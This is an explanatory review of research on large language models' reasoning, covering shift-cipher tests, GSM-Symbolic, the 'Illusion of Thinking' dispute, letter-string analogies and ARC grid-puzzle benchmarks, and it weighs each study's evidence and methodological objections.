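A model can also have a habit that works on many tests. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, argued that training on next-word prediction (also called autoregression) should bias LLMs towards common tasks and likely sentences, even where likelihood is irrelevant. They compared this with how biologists explain animals' abilities. Clark's nutcrackers, which bury thousands of seeds and dig them up months later, do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which depend much less on buried food.

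Their main example is the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!" Decoding is no harder with a shift of 12, but 13 is over 100 times more common in internet text because people use it to hide spoilers and puzzle hints. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. Given the same sentence with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." Each of the first four words of this answer has the right number of letters, as if GPT-4 had picked up the word lengths and filled in likely English words.

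McCoy and colleagues tested the effect of the answer's probability by starting with ordinary news sentences such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made a less likely version by replacing some words ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?") and a very unlikely one by shuffling the result ("Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"). With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones.

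Bayes' rule explains why they expected this. For a coded message $x$ and a possible decoding $y$,

$$P(y\mid x)\propto P(x\mid y)\,P(y).$$

Only one sentence can produce a given coded message, so $P(x\mid y)$, the probability of the message given the sentence, should be zero for all other sentences, and how likely the sentence is as English, $P(y)$, should not matter. But a neural network's estimates are rarely that exact. If the network judges that the correct sentence fits the code ten times better than another sentence, but the other is a hundred times more likely as English, the network will favor the wrong sentence by a factor of ten.

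McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks and found similar effects in many of them. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When they asked it to multiply the same number by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. It reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% when it was an unlikely one. Both models spelled over 99% of 1,000 test words correctly, so an inability to spell does not explain their trouble with ciphers.

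The claim is only that some tasks are harder for LLMs than others, not that LLMs can't do them. Some of this behavior may also be humanlike. A person decoding a message by hand will guess the end of a word from its beginning, and would probably make more mistakes with shuffled sentences too. The difference between shifts of 12 and 13 is better evidence of an unhuman process, since someone who understands the method can use it with any shift.

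In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Most of the gap between common and rare tasks had disappeared. The model formed acronyms from the first letters of words 100% of the time and from the second letters 99.9% of the time. The gap came back when the tasks got harder. For example, when all the words in a list began with "i", the model was better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse order. Accuracy also still depended a good deal on how probable the answer was. On ciphers, it ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely.

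Even when o1-preview was equally accurate on the common and rare versions of a task, it sometimes wrote a much longer chain of thought for the rare one, as it did for second-letter acronyms. Further training seems to have given the model a method that works on rare tasks without removing its bias towards likely text. A benchmark that reports only accuracy would not show the difference in length.

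### Changed numbers and smaller kiwis

School mathematics is a fairer test of reasoning than ciphers, because LLMs' training data contains plenty of it. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K into templates and used a program to generate 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. They also made harder versions with one or two extra conditions, such as a discount on bills over $10. In a final set, they added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

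In one of these problems, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of them.

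| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3 8B (instruction-tuned) | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

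The drops from changing names and numbers are the least convincing part of the evidence. Mirzadeh and colleagues write that all models did worse, but o1-mini and this version of Llama 3 did slightly better. A score based on 100 questions is also imprecise. If a model's true accuracy is 96%, the standard error of its score is $\sqrt{0.96\times 0.04/100}$, or about two percentage points, so o1-preview's drop of 3.3 points could easily be chance. The statisticians Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov made this objection more thoroughly. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that, on their critics' assumptions, the drops are not statistically significant.

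They reply that these assumptions treat each answer as a toss of a weighted coin, whereas someone who really understands a problem should get it right every time, whether the girl in it is called Sophie or Anna. Gemma 2 9B sometimes failed a renamed problem after solving the original. The objection is reasonable for a small model that often gave inconsistent answers, but getting it right every time is too strict a definition of understanding, because people make slips too, as Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge.

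Adding the irrelevant clause lowered scores by far more than chance could explain. Even o1-preview scored 15 points lower than on the same kind of problem without the clause, and GPT-4o scored 32 points lower. Mirzadeh and colleagues think the models turn phrases into operations because similar phrases called for those operations in training. In one problem, the task is to work out what Liam should pay now for some school supplies, and the irrelevant clause says that prices were 10% lower last year. The right answer is $291, but o1-preview took 10% off today's prices and answered $261.90. That error is hard to explain except as a failure to follow the question.

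Other items are less clear. In one, a shopper buys ten loaves and ten muffins and plans to give some of each away, and the question is how much more the loaves cost. The models left the donated items out of the calculation. That is wrong, but a reader might reasonably assume the question mentions the donation for a reason. Hu and colleagues raised the same problem with the altered stories about false beliefs. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not give their problems to people, so we don't know how many schoolchildren would also subtract the small kiwis.

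The researchers showed Llama 3 8B eight solved versions of a problem, then asked it the same problem with an irrelevant clause added. The examples should have helped if the model had misunderstood what the question wanted, but it did no better than without them. Some weaker models improved a lot with the same help, and nobody has explained why.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier. The table suggests that stronger models are less easily distracted, and the models of 2026 are far stronger. The kiwi problem is no longer a good test, because it has been famous for two years and any new model has probably trained on discussions of it. SimpleBench is a better guide. It has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, many of them trick questions. Nine people averaged 83.7% and Claude Fable scored 81.9%. The benchmark's creators used to claim on its website that people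 outperformed every model tested, but they have now crossed that out.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Researchers can test a model's robustness by adding irrelevant, misleading details to a problem, or by making the problem longer while keeping its rules the same. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple took the second approach with four puzzles. Their paper, *The Illusion of Thinking*, reported that reasoning models' accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles were long enough. The paper got a lot of press coverage, and many people took it as proof that the models could not reason.

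The best-known of the four puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi. The solver has to move a stack of disks, largest at the bottom, from one peg to another, moving one disk at a time and never placing a disk on a smaller one. A third peg serves as a spare. To move $n$ disks, the solver moves the top $n-1$ to the spare peg, then the largest disk to its destination, then the $n-1$ on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so $n$ disks take at least $2^n-1$ moves. Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

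In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Checker Jumping, the solver must make two rows of checkers swap places, and in Blocks World, the solver must rearrange stacks of blocks.

The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had to write out every move. Ordinary LLMs did as well as reasoning models or better on the easiest puzzles, reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium length, and both kinds failed completely on the longest. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. As they neared the length at which they failed, the models began writing shorter chains of thought, though they had plenty of tokens left. When the prompt included the full method for solving the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, the models failed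 at about the same length as before.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) argued that most of this came from the experiment's design. The reply began as a joke of sorts, and Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen's first objection is that long solutions exceed the token limit. A move takes about 10 tokens, so a limit of 64,000 tokens allows about 6,400 moves, enough for 12 disks (4,095 moves) but not for 13 (8,191). Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks.

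But eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit. He suggests that the models decide to stop early, and quotes one output that reads "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". This may explain some failures, but not the typical one, because with eight disks the first mistake came at around move 40 of 255. A model that understood the puzzle and stopped only to keep its answer short would have made no mistakes before it stopped.

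Another possible explanation is that small errors add up. If a model gets each token right with probability 0.999, it will write 2,550 tokens without an error only 8% of the time, however well it understands the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues reply that DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when they removed the randomness from its choice of tokens. That rules out unlucky sampling, but a model can make errors without randomness.

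The positions of the mistakes are more informative, because they show that slips were not equally likely throughout and became more common when there were more disks to keep track of. If the chance of a slip were constant and the first mistake typically came at move 40, that chance would be about 1 in 40 per move. A model with that error rate would complete the 31 moves for five disks less than half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved that puzzle almost every time. It also made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with ten.

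*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the length explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. This kept each answer short, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, and often moved disks back and forth endlessly, though every move was legal.

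Lawsen's objection to River Crossing was much more damaging. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution, and Shojaee and colleagues had marked the models wrong for failing to find one. They have withdrawn those cases, but they say that most of their models had already failed on the three-pair puzzle, which takes only 11 moves.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with three pairs, and with a boat for four it could take 100 pairs across in nearly 200 moves. That puzzle is long but easy, because two pairs can keep rowing over and sending one pair back with the boat. The model did badly with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work, so length alone is a poor measure of difficulty. Shojaee and colleagues partly agree. They suggest that their models managed 100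 moves of the Tower of Hanoi but only about four of River Crossing because long River Crossing solutions are rare online. McCoy and colleagues would predict this kind of effect.

Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. Nearly all the programs worked, though he ran only a few trials. He concludes that the models understand the method and only have trouble writing out every move. Shojaee and colleagues answer that the program is in many textbooks, so a model can write it from memory. They compare Lawsen's test to letting a student use software in an exam on integration.

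Each is right that the other's test gives little evidence about reasoning, because a model could recite a famous program without understanding it, or make a mistake somewhere in hundreds of mechanical moves despite understanding the puzzle. Most people who understand the Tower of Hanoi would also make a mistake if they had to write out 255 moves without a board, but Shojaee and colleagues did not test any people.

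The finding that survives is narrower than the title suggests. The reasoning models of 2025 could not reliably carry out a long procedure step by step, even when they knew the rule and had room to write. The best models of 2026 appear to have the same weakness. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), which tested a different kind of reasoning problem, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol almost never got the next step right at the greatest depth tested, 255, but were nearly perfect when they could run code. These results are good evidence that LLMs do not follow a procedure the way a computer does, but poor evidence that they reason differently from people, who also use a computer or a pencil when a calculation gets long.

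### Getting easy questions right every time

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The researchers grouped the questions into families of four, each with an original and three close variants.

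On a single try, the five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right. When the researchers required a model to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, the average for these five fell to 85.8%. The best of them scored 92.4%. Faisal (2026) identifies it as GPT-6.2 Astra in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. For the weakest of the 18 models, the gap between getting a family right at least once and getting it right consistently was 80 percentage points.

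Part of this drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with its mistakes scattered at random, will give four right answers in a row only 89% of the time. So 85.8% doesn't show that the variants confused the models in the way the small kiwis did. People would also lose marks under this rule, because even when most people can answer a question, not everyone gets it right every time.

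Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five slightly older models got it wrong at least once in four tries and the failure would strike people as absurd. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it doesn't produce a fair sample of easy questions, so the scores don't measure how often models fail at simple tasks in general.

The five best models all scored 100% when graded on their best result from several tries. They could do every kind of task in the exam, and their mistakes were lapses of performance more than gaps in competence. Most of the lapses had little to do with reasoning in words, because 73% of the wrong answers were in visual perception, where a longer chain of thought helped far less than it did with text and symbols. A model that miscounts the mugs in a picture may still reason correctly from the wrong number.

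## The dispute over letter-string analogies

Researchers also argued at length over whether language models' failures on letter puzzles came from counting or from reasoning, and each side answered the other with new experiments. Mitchell, who took part, writes in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that this kind of back-and-forth is common in psychology but rare in evaluating AI.

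One example of a letter-string analogy is "If a b c changes to a b d, what does p q r s change to?" Most people move the last letter one step along the alphabet, as in the example, and answer p q r t. The rule "replace the last letter with d" also fits the example and gives p q r d, but few people choose that answer, so researchers usually count only the more popular kind as correct.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed these puzzles in the 1980s as a simplified world for studying how people make analogies. He and Mitchell developed a computer program, Copycat, that solved them. The puzzles require abstraction but almost no knowledge beyond the order of the alphabet. The solver has to see "c became d" as "the last letter moved one step forward", a description that also fits other strings. People use the same skill when they apply what they know about one situation to another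 that looks different. Tests of analogy are among the best measures of how well a person reasons about new problems.

### GPT-3 against the students

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3 four kinds of analogy problem and compared it with people, mostly students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The problems were letter strings, analogies between pairs of words, analogies between stories, and a new task called digit matrices. A digit matrix is a three-by-three grid of numbers with the last one missing. If the rows are 2 3 4, 3 4 5 and 4 5 blank, the answer is 6. The researchers modelled this task on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a well-known intelligence test that uses pictures.

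GPT-3 beat the average student on letter strings and digit matrices. On letter strings, its odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times the students' odds. If the students had solved half of the puzzles, GPT-3 would have solved 64%. The kinds of letter puzzle that were harder for students also tended to be harder for GPT-3, with a correlation of 0.7. On most of the word analogies, GPT-3 did about as well as people, or better. In a replication with the same title, de Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) confirmed the digit-matrix result with Mixtral, a model with openly available parameters.

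The students were clearly better at the stories. In one, a mule suspects that some pears are rotten and wants to check, but can't reach them. The test-taker has to choose the better analogy from two stories about a girl in a record shop. In the right one, she suspects that some records are bad and wants to check, but can't afford them. In the wrong one, she wants the records, can't afford them, and then decides that they are probably boring. The two stories contain much the same events, so the test-taker has to notice which events caused which.

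GPT-3 could also use an analogy to solve a problem. In the problem, a doctor has to destroy a tumour with rays, but a ray strong enough to do so would harm the healthy tissue around it. The intended solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. GPT-3 found this solution only after it was given a story about a general who split up his army and attacked a fortress along several roads.

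Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had an emergent ability to reason by analogy "zero-shot", meaning without any training on the task. They suggested it might have developed mechanisms similar to people's, but allowed that its intelligence might be fundamentally different.

### A shuffled alphabet

In *Response*, Hodel and West (2023) objected to calling the letter-string results zero-shot without first ruling out that GPT-3 had trained on such puzzles. Webb and colleagues had acknowledged during peer review that a number of web pages discuss these puzzles. Hodel and West also offered another explanation for why the same puzzles were hard for GPT-3 and for students. People may post fewer solutions online to puzzles they find hard, which would leave GPT-3 fewer examples to learn from.

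A counterfactual task changes one of the usual assumptions of a familiar task to test how much a model depends on familiar material. The term comes from *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), which tested GPT-4 and three other models on tasks such as arithmetic in base 9, where 7 plus 5 is written as 13 (one nine and three ones). A model with a general method of adding should do about as well in base 9 as in base 10. On most of the counterfactual tasks, the models did better than chance but worse than on the usual versions. They seem to have had some general ability but also to have relied on habits that worked only under the usual conditions.

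Hodel and West shuffled the alphabet. In their new order, the sixth to tenth letters are b, f, z, t and n, and the 21st to 25th are p, d, i, c and s.

Using this alphabet, if b f z t changes to b f z n, what does p d i c change to?

The letters b, f, z and t are consecutive in the new alphabet, and n comes right after t, so the last letter has moved one step forward, as in the ordinary puzzle. The letters p, d, i and c are also consecutive, and s comes right after c, so the answer is p d i s.

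In some of their puzzles, Hodel and West also moved letters two steps instead of one. With both changes, GPT-3 solved fewer than 10% of the puzzles in four of the six types. It did much better at removing a repeated letter and sorting a jumbled string, neither of which requires coming up with a new letter. The 121 students who took the test did about as well on the altered puzzles as on the ordinary ones. This surprised Webb, who had expected people to find the altered puzzles much harder too.

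The students' results show that the altered puzzles were reasonable. Given its results, GPT-3 probably had no general idea of "the next letter in whatever order applies here". But the longer steps lowered its accuracy even in the ordinary alphabet, so the new order was only part of the difficulty.

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) answered that they had invented the digit matrices for their study, so GPT-3 could not have memorised them. They thought it equally implausible that GPT-3 had seen their puzzles linking letters to temperatures, in which p q r changes to p q s and the solver has to change "cold cool warm" to "cold cool hot". This is a good reply to the claim that GPT-3 was only reciting, but it doesn't explain the failures with the shuffled alphabet.

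### More variations

Lewis and Mitchell (2024) ran a larger set of tests in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the whole alphabet with a list of symbols. They also altered the digit matrices by moving the blank away from the bottom right corner or by replacing the digits with symbols. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

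| Task | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest letter strings, all alphabets | 75.4 | 48.8 | 35.0 | 45.2 |
| Hardest letter strings, ordinary and shuffled alphabets | 26.0 | 16.0 | 7.8 | 19.5 |
| Original digit matrices | 71.5 | not tested | 81.3 | 81.0 |
| Matrices with the blank moved | 77.1 | not tested | 48.0 | 47.7 |
| Matrices with symbols | 70.4 | not tested | 79.0 | 79.2 |

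On the simplest letter strings, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse with the altered ones, and worst with symbols. In the hardest puzzles, the two strings differed in three other ways. For example, the second might run backwards and have doubled letters. People and models both did so badly on these, even with the ordinary alphabet, that the results are little use for judging robustness.

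Lewis and Mitchell also asked the models which letter came before or after a given letter in the new alphabets. GPT-4 answered correctly at least 97% of the time, so it could follow the new letter order, but it still got more than half of even the simplest puzzles wrong.

The matrix results are more mixed. Replacing digits with symbols barely changed the models' accuracy, so they were not relying on familiar digits, and they still did better than people. Moving the blank lowered their accuracy by more than 30 percentage points, although GPT-4 could always identify its position. When the blank comes last, the answer is the next item in the text, which is what LLMs learn to predict. The drop may therefore reflect how LLMs produce text more than how well they find patterns. It is still evidence that they solve the problems differently from people, who did no worse when the blank moved.

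On the stories, GPT-4 chose correctly 18 times out of 18 when the right story came first, but 13 out of 18 when it came second. People were right 78% of the time in either order. Rewording the right story lowered GPT-4's score from 86% to 72% and people's from 78% to 70%. With only 18 stories, the difference between those drops could be due to chance. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on both versions.

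### Counting or analogy?

Webb and colleagues argued instead that LLMs failed with shuffled alphabets because they are bad at counting, which the solver has to do to find each letter's position in an unfamiliar list. They had made a similar argument about GPT-3 in their first paper. GPT-3 could not work out how to move gumballs to a bowl that was out of reach, a problem from a study of children. But it could explain how the problem matched a story about a genie moving jewels, so they thought it lacked physical understanding rather than the ability to see analogies.

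To test the counting explanation, Webb and colleagues (2025) used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run computer code. It used the code to replace letters with their positions in the alphabet. In the example above, b f z t → b f z n becomes

$$6\;\;7\;\;8\;\;9\;\rightarrow\;6\;\;7\;\;8\;\;10,$$

and p d i c becomes 21 22 23 24. Adding one to the last number gives 25, which is the position of s. Nobody told GPT-4 to use code in this way or that positions mattered.

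GPT-4 did about as well as people when it could run code, but solved only 21.7% of the puzzles when it couldn't. When the researchers kept the setup from the code version but told GPT-4 not to run any code, it solved 22.5%, so the improvement came from running code. Writing out a chain of thought also helped, but much less. When asked how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet, GPT-4 was right only 10.8% of the time, even though the letters were never more than two places apart.

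In the 2024 version of the reply, Webb and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on a second shuffled alphabet they had made. The results were nearly the same, so the model had not simply learned the answers from Hodel and West's published puzzles. It also usually explained its correct answers accurately. These results refute the idea that a system built on an LLM can solve such puzzles only if it has seen similar ones before. They are weaker evidence that counting was the original problem.

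Lewis and Mitchell reply that the solver doesn't need to know that b is the sixth letter or p the 21st, only that n comes straight after t. Hofstadter and Mitchell had deliberately kept arithmetic out of the puzzles to study more general mechanisms of analogy. Lewis and Mitchell aren't surprised that GPT-4 did well once it had turned the letters into a familiar number pattern. They add that code helped less with repairing or sorting strings, and that Webb and colleagues did not try it with symbols.

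Webb and colleagues accept that people don't solve these puzzles by running code. But they point out that people also tackle unfamiliar problems by turning them into familiar ones, so this part of GPT-4's approach was arguably humanlike.

Lewis and Mitchell have the stronger argument about the simplest puzzles. GPT-4 could name the next letter almost perfectly when asked, but it apparently had trouble noticing that "next letter" was the relation between t and n, which is a large part of making the analogy. Counting is a more plausible obstacle when a letter moves two places, and the people in Webb and colleagues' study also found those puzzles harder. Webb and colleagues' conclusion still holds as a claim about performance, because GPT-4 with code solved the altered puzzles about as well as people did.

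### Children and a secret code

For *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?* (2026), Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, including Mitchell, made puzzles simple enough for children. They tested 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four models from 2024. Each attempted five puzzles in the ordinary alphabet, then puzzles with the same rules in the Greek alphabet and in a list of symbols. The researchers told the children that the unfamiliar characters were "secret code" letters.

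The list of symbols begins `* @ % ! ^ # ~`. If `@ %` changes to `@ !`, then `^ #` changes to `^ ~`, because each change replaces the last symbol with the next one in the list. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

| Group | Ordinary alphabet | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
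| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

GPT-4o did much better than the children with the ordinary alphabet but much worse with symbols. The children made many mistakes, but they didn't make more when the characters were unfamiliar. The children generalized better, which the results for the ordinary alphabet alone wouldn't show.

Stevenson and colleagues asked the models directly which character came one or two places before or after another. Claude 3.5 did about equally well in all three alphabets, even though its analogy scores fell. The models could apply a repetition rule in any alphabet, because repeating a symbol doesn't depend on the list's order. But all four had trouble with the symbol list when they had to infer from an example that a symbol had moved back one place or forward two. Claude's difficulty, at least, looks more like trouble seeing the relation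 than ignorance of the order. The models also sometimes copied the change literally, like the person who answers p q r d, but the children and adults did not.

An important limitation of the study is that the researchers allowed the models only ten tokens per answer. The models therefore could not write out any steps, whereas a child can look along the list before answering. The symbol list printed in the paper also does not match the answer key for three of the five puzzles. This is probably a misprint, since adults scored 89%, but if the models saw the printed list, some of their answers marked wrong may have been right.

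### Do people still have the advantage?

These comparisons with people used models from 2024 or earlier, and most didn't let the models work through a problem before answering, so they don't show whether people are still better than the reasoning models of 2026. Lewis and Mitchell left tests of reasoning models for later work. They agree with Webb and colleagues that a simple prompt without worked examples is the most interesting test. Such a prompt is a sensible way to find out what a model can do immediately, but a poor way to compare its best performance with that of people, who can think for as long as they like.

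The gap may be smaller now. GPT-4 had already closed it on puzzles with a shuffled alphabet when it could run code. McCoy and colleagues found that o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did almost as well on many rare versions of tasks as on common ones. According to the survey *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), Claude 3 matched people in a 2024 study of puzzles that combined word meanings with strings of characters, but two other models did not.

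Some of the old difficulties remain in small models. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested two of them on three-letter puzzles in the ordinary alphabet. After two solved examples, they could usually move the last letter forward, but had more trouble moving the first letter back. When the first letter had to move back, one of the models, Gemma, got it right only 24% of the time, although it always copied the last letter correctly. The children and models that Stevenson and colleagues tested also had trouble moving backwards.

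Reasoning models have had mixed results on other analogy tests. In *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), they correctly answered 83% to 91% of the analogy questions and 73% to 78% of the deduction questions. But *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?* reports that o3-mini's accuracy on a text version of Raven-style matrices fell from 86.6% to 17.0% when the matrices became larger, used a wider range of values and included simulated uncertainty about what they contained. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 80.6% to 23.2%. A program that combines a neural network with explicit rules fell only from 98.6% to 88.0%, so the harder matrices were still solvable. However, both reasoning models date from early 2025, and people might not do well on the harder matrices either.

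## Grid puzzles: right answers and wrong rules

AI companies usually report a new model's score on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of analogy puzzles made of coloured grids, or on one of its successors. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced ARC in 2019, along with a definition of intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. By this definition, a program's skill at chess after millions of games against itself is not, on its own, evidence of intelligence. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs competitions on the puzzles, shortens the definition to "Intelligence is efficiency" in its *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings*.

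Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a change. The solver must work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the grids are three cells by three, and every row of the first grid has one grey cell. In the second grid, each row has a single colour, which depends on whether the grey cell was on the left, in the middle or on the right. A solver who notices this can find the three colours in the examples and fill in the new grid.

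Chollet meant the puzzles to require only what he calls core knowledge, such as the idea of an object, small numbers and simple geometry, which he considers close to innate in people. In each puzzle, the skill to learn is the rule, and the solver has only the examples to practice on. More than one rule can fit the same examples, so the solver also has to assume that the simplest is the right one.

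### From o3 to games without instructions

Early scores rose quickly, as Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) recount in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. The best program in the 2024 competition scored about 54%, but the grand prize required more than 85%. That December, a preview version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76% on a separate set of 100 puzzles, and 88% at a higher effort setting. People had averaged 64% on a somewhat easier set. Models have since approached the maximum on these original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1.

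ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, with harder puzzles that people could still solve without training. The winner of that year's competition scored 24%. By December 2025, the startup Poetiq had reached 75% on the public puzzles with a system built on GPT-5.2, well above human level according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). Faisal reports in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) that four teams passed 85% on the private puzzles in the latest competition and the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%. The teams built these systems for the competition, so the scores don't show what an ordinary LLM can do. A network more than 2,000 times smaller than GPT-3 scored 36% on the public leaderboard, so a fair number of the puzzles evidently don't require general intelligence.

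ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. According to Chollet (2026), people could solve every game when the benchmark came out in March 2026, while the leading models scored below 1%. In July GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called scandalous for a model so good at mathematics and code.

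The scores then rose very quickly, but they depend on the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes on its moves. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. A provider adapter instead keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses it when it gets long. The table gives scores in percent.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
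|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | not reported |

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) draws the conclusion in its title from gaps like these. But the adapter only lets the model keep its own earlier reasoning, much as a person playing a game remembers what they were thinking a move ago. The standard harness is fairer for comparing models with each other, but the adapter is probably fairer for comparing a model with a person.

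With the adapter, Astra also learned the games efficiently. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares it with about 500 members of the public. On 96% of the levels, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person who completed the level, and on average it needed about half as many. Constantin reports that ARC Prize revised five of its measures after publication, so the exact figures may have changed. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to continue to distinguish people from AI. The comparison counts only a player's actions in the game and leaves out what Astra learned in training.

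Astra's notes are also relevant to Mitchell and Krakauer's idea that people understand things through compact causal models. Astra invented a shorthand for each game's objects, rules and plans, with entries such as "extend8 to3". In the standard harness these notes were its only memory between moves, so they must have contributed to its result. ARC Prize says the result doesn't show that Astra has artificial general intelligence, because the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals.

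### Asking for the rule

An ARC score depends only on the output grids, so a model can get full marks with a wrong rule that happens to produce the right grid. Beger and colleagues, who include Mitchell, therefore also asked models to state the rule. They used ConceptARC, a set of easier puzzles that Mitchell and two colleagues published in 2023. It has 480 test grids, 30 for each of 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". The researchers tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compared them with people who took part in the 2023 study. They judged by hand whether each rule was the one the puzzle's designers intended, an unintended rule that still fitted the examples, or incorrect.

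In one puzzle, the solver sees a row of coloured cells and has to answer with the colour in the middle. The models received the grids as text, with a digit for each colour. Claude's rule was to take the second smallest of the digits that appeared least often. The rule fitted every example and produced the right answer. For a row coded 3 5 8, it gives 5, which is also the middle colour. But for 5 3 8, it still gives 5, although the middle colour is 3.

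The digits are arbitrary labels, so their order should not matter. In another puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini instead sorted the shapes by size, with the digits as a tie-breaker, and removed the first two. This rule also fitted the examples but gave the wrong output for the new grid.

Some unintended rules had nothing to do with the digits. In one puzzle, the solver must find the bottom shape in a pile of overlapping shapes. Claude looked for the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it, which usually works because the other shapes hide most of the bottom one. This rule would also have worked on the puzzle's other test grids, but it would fail if the bottom shape were solid and barely covered while a shape above it was full of holes.

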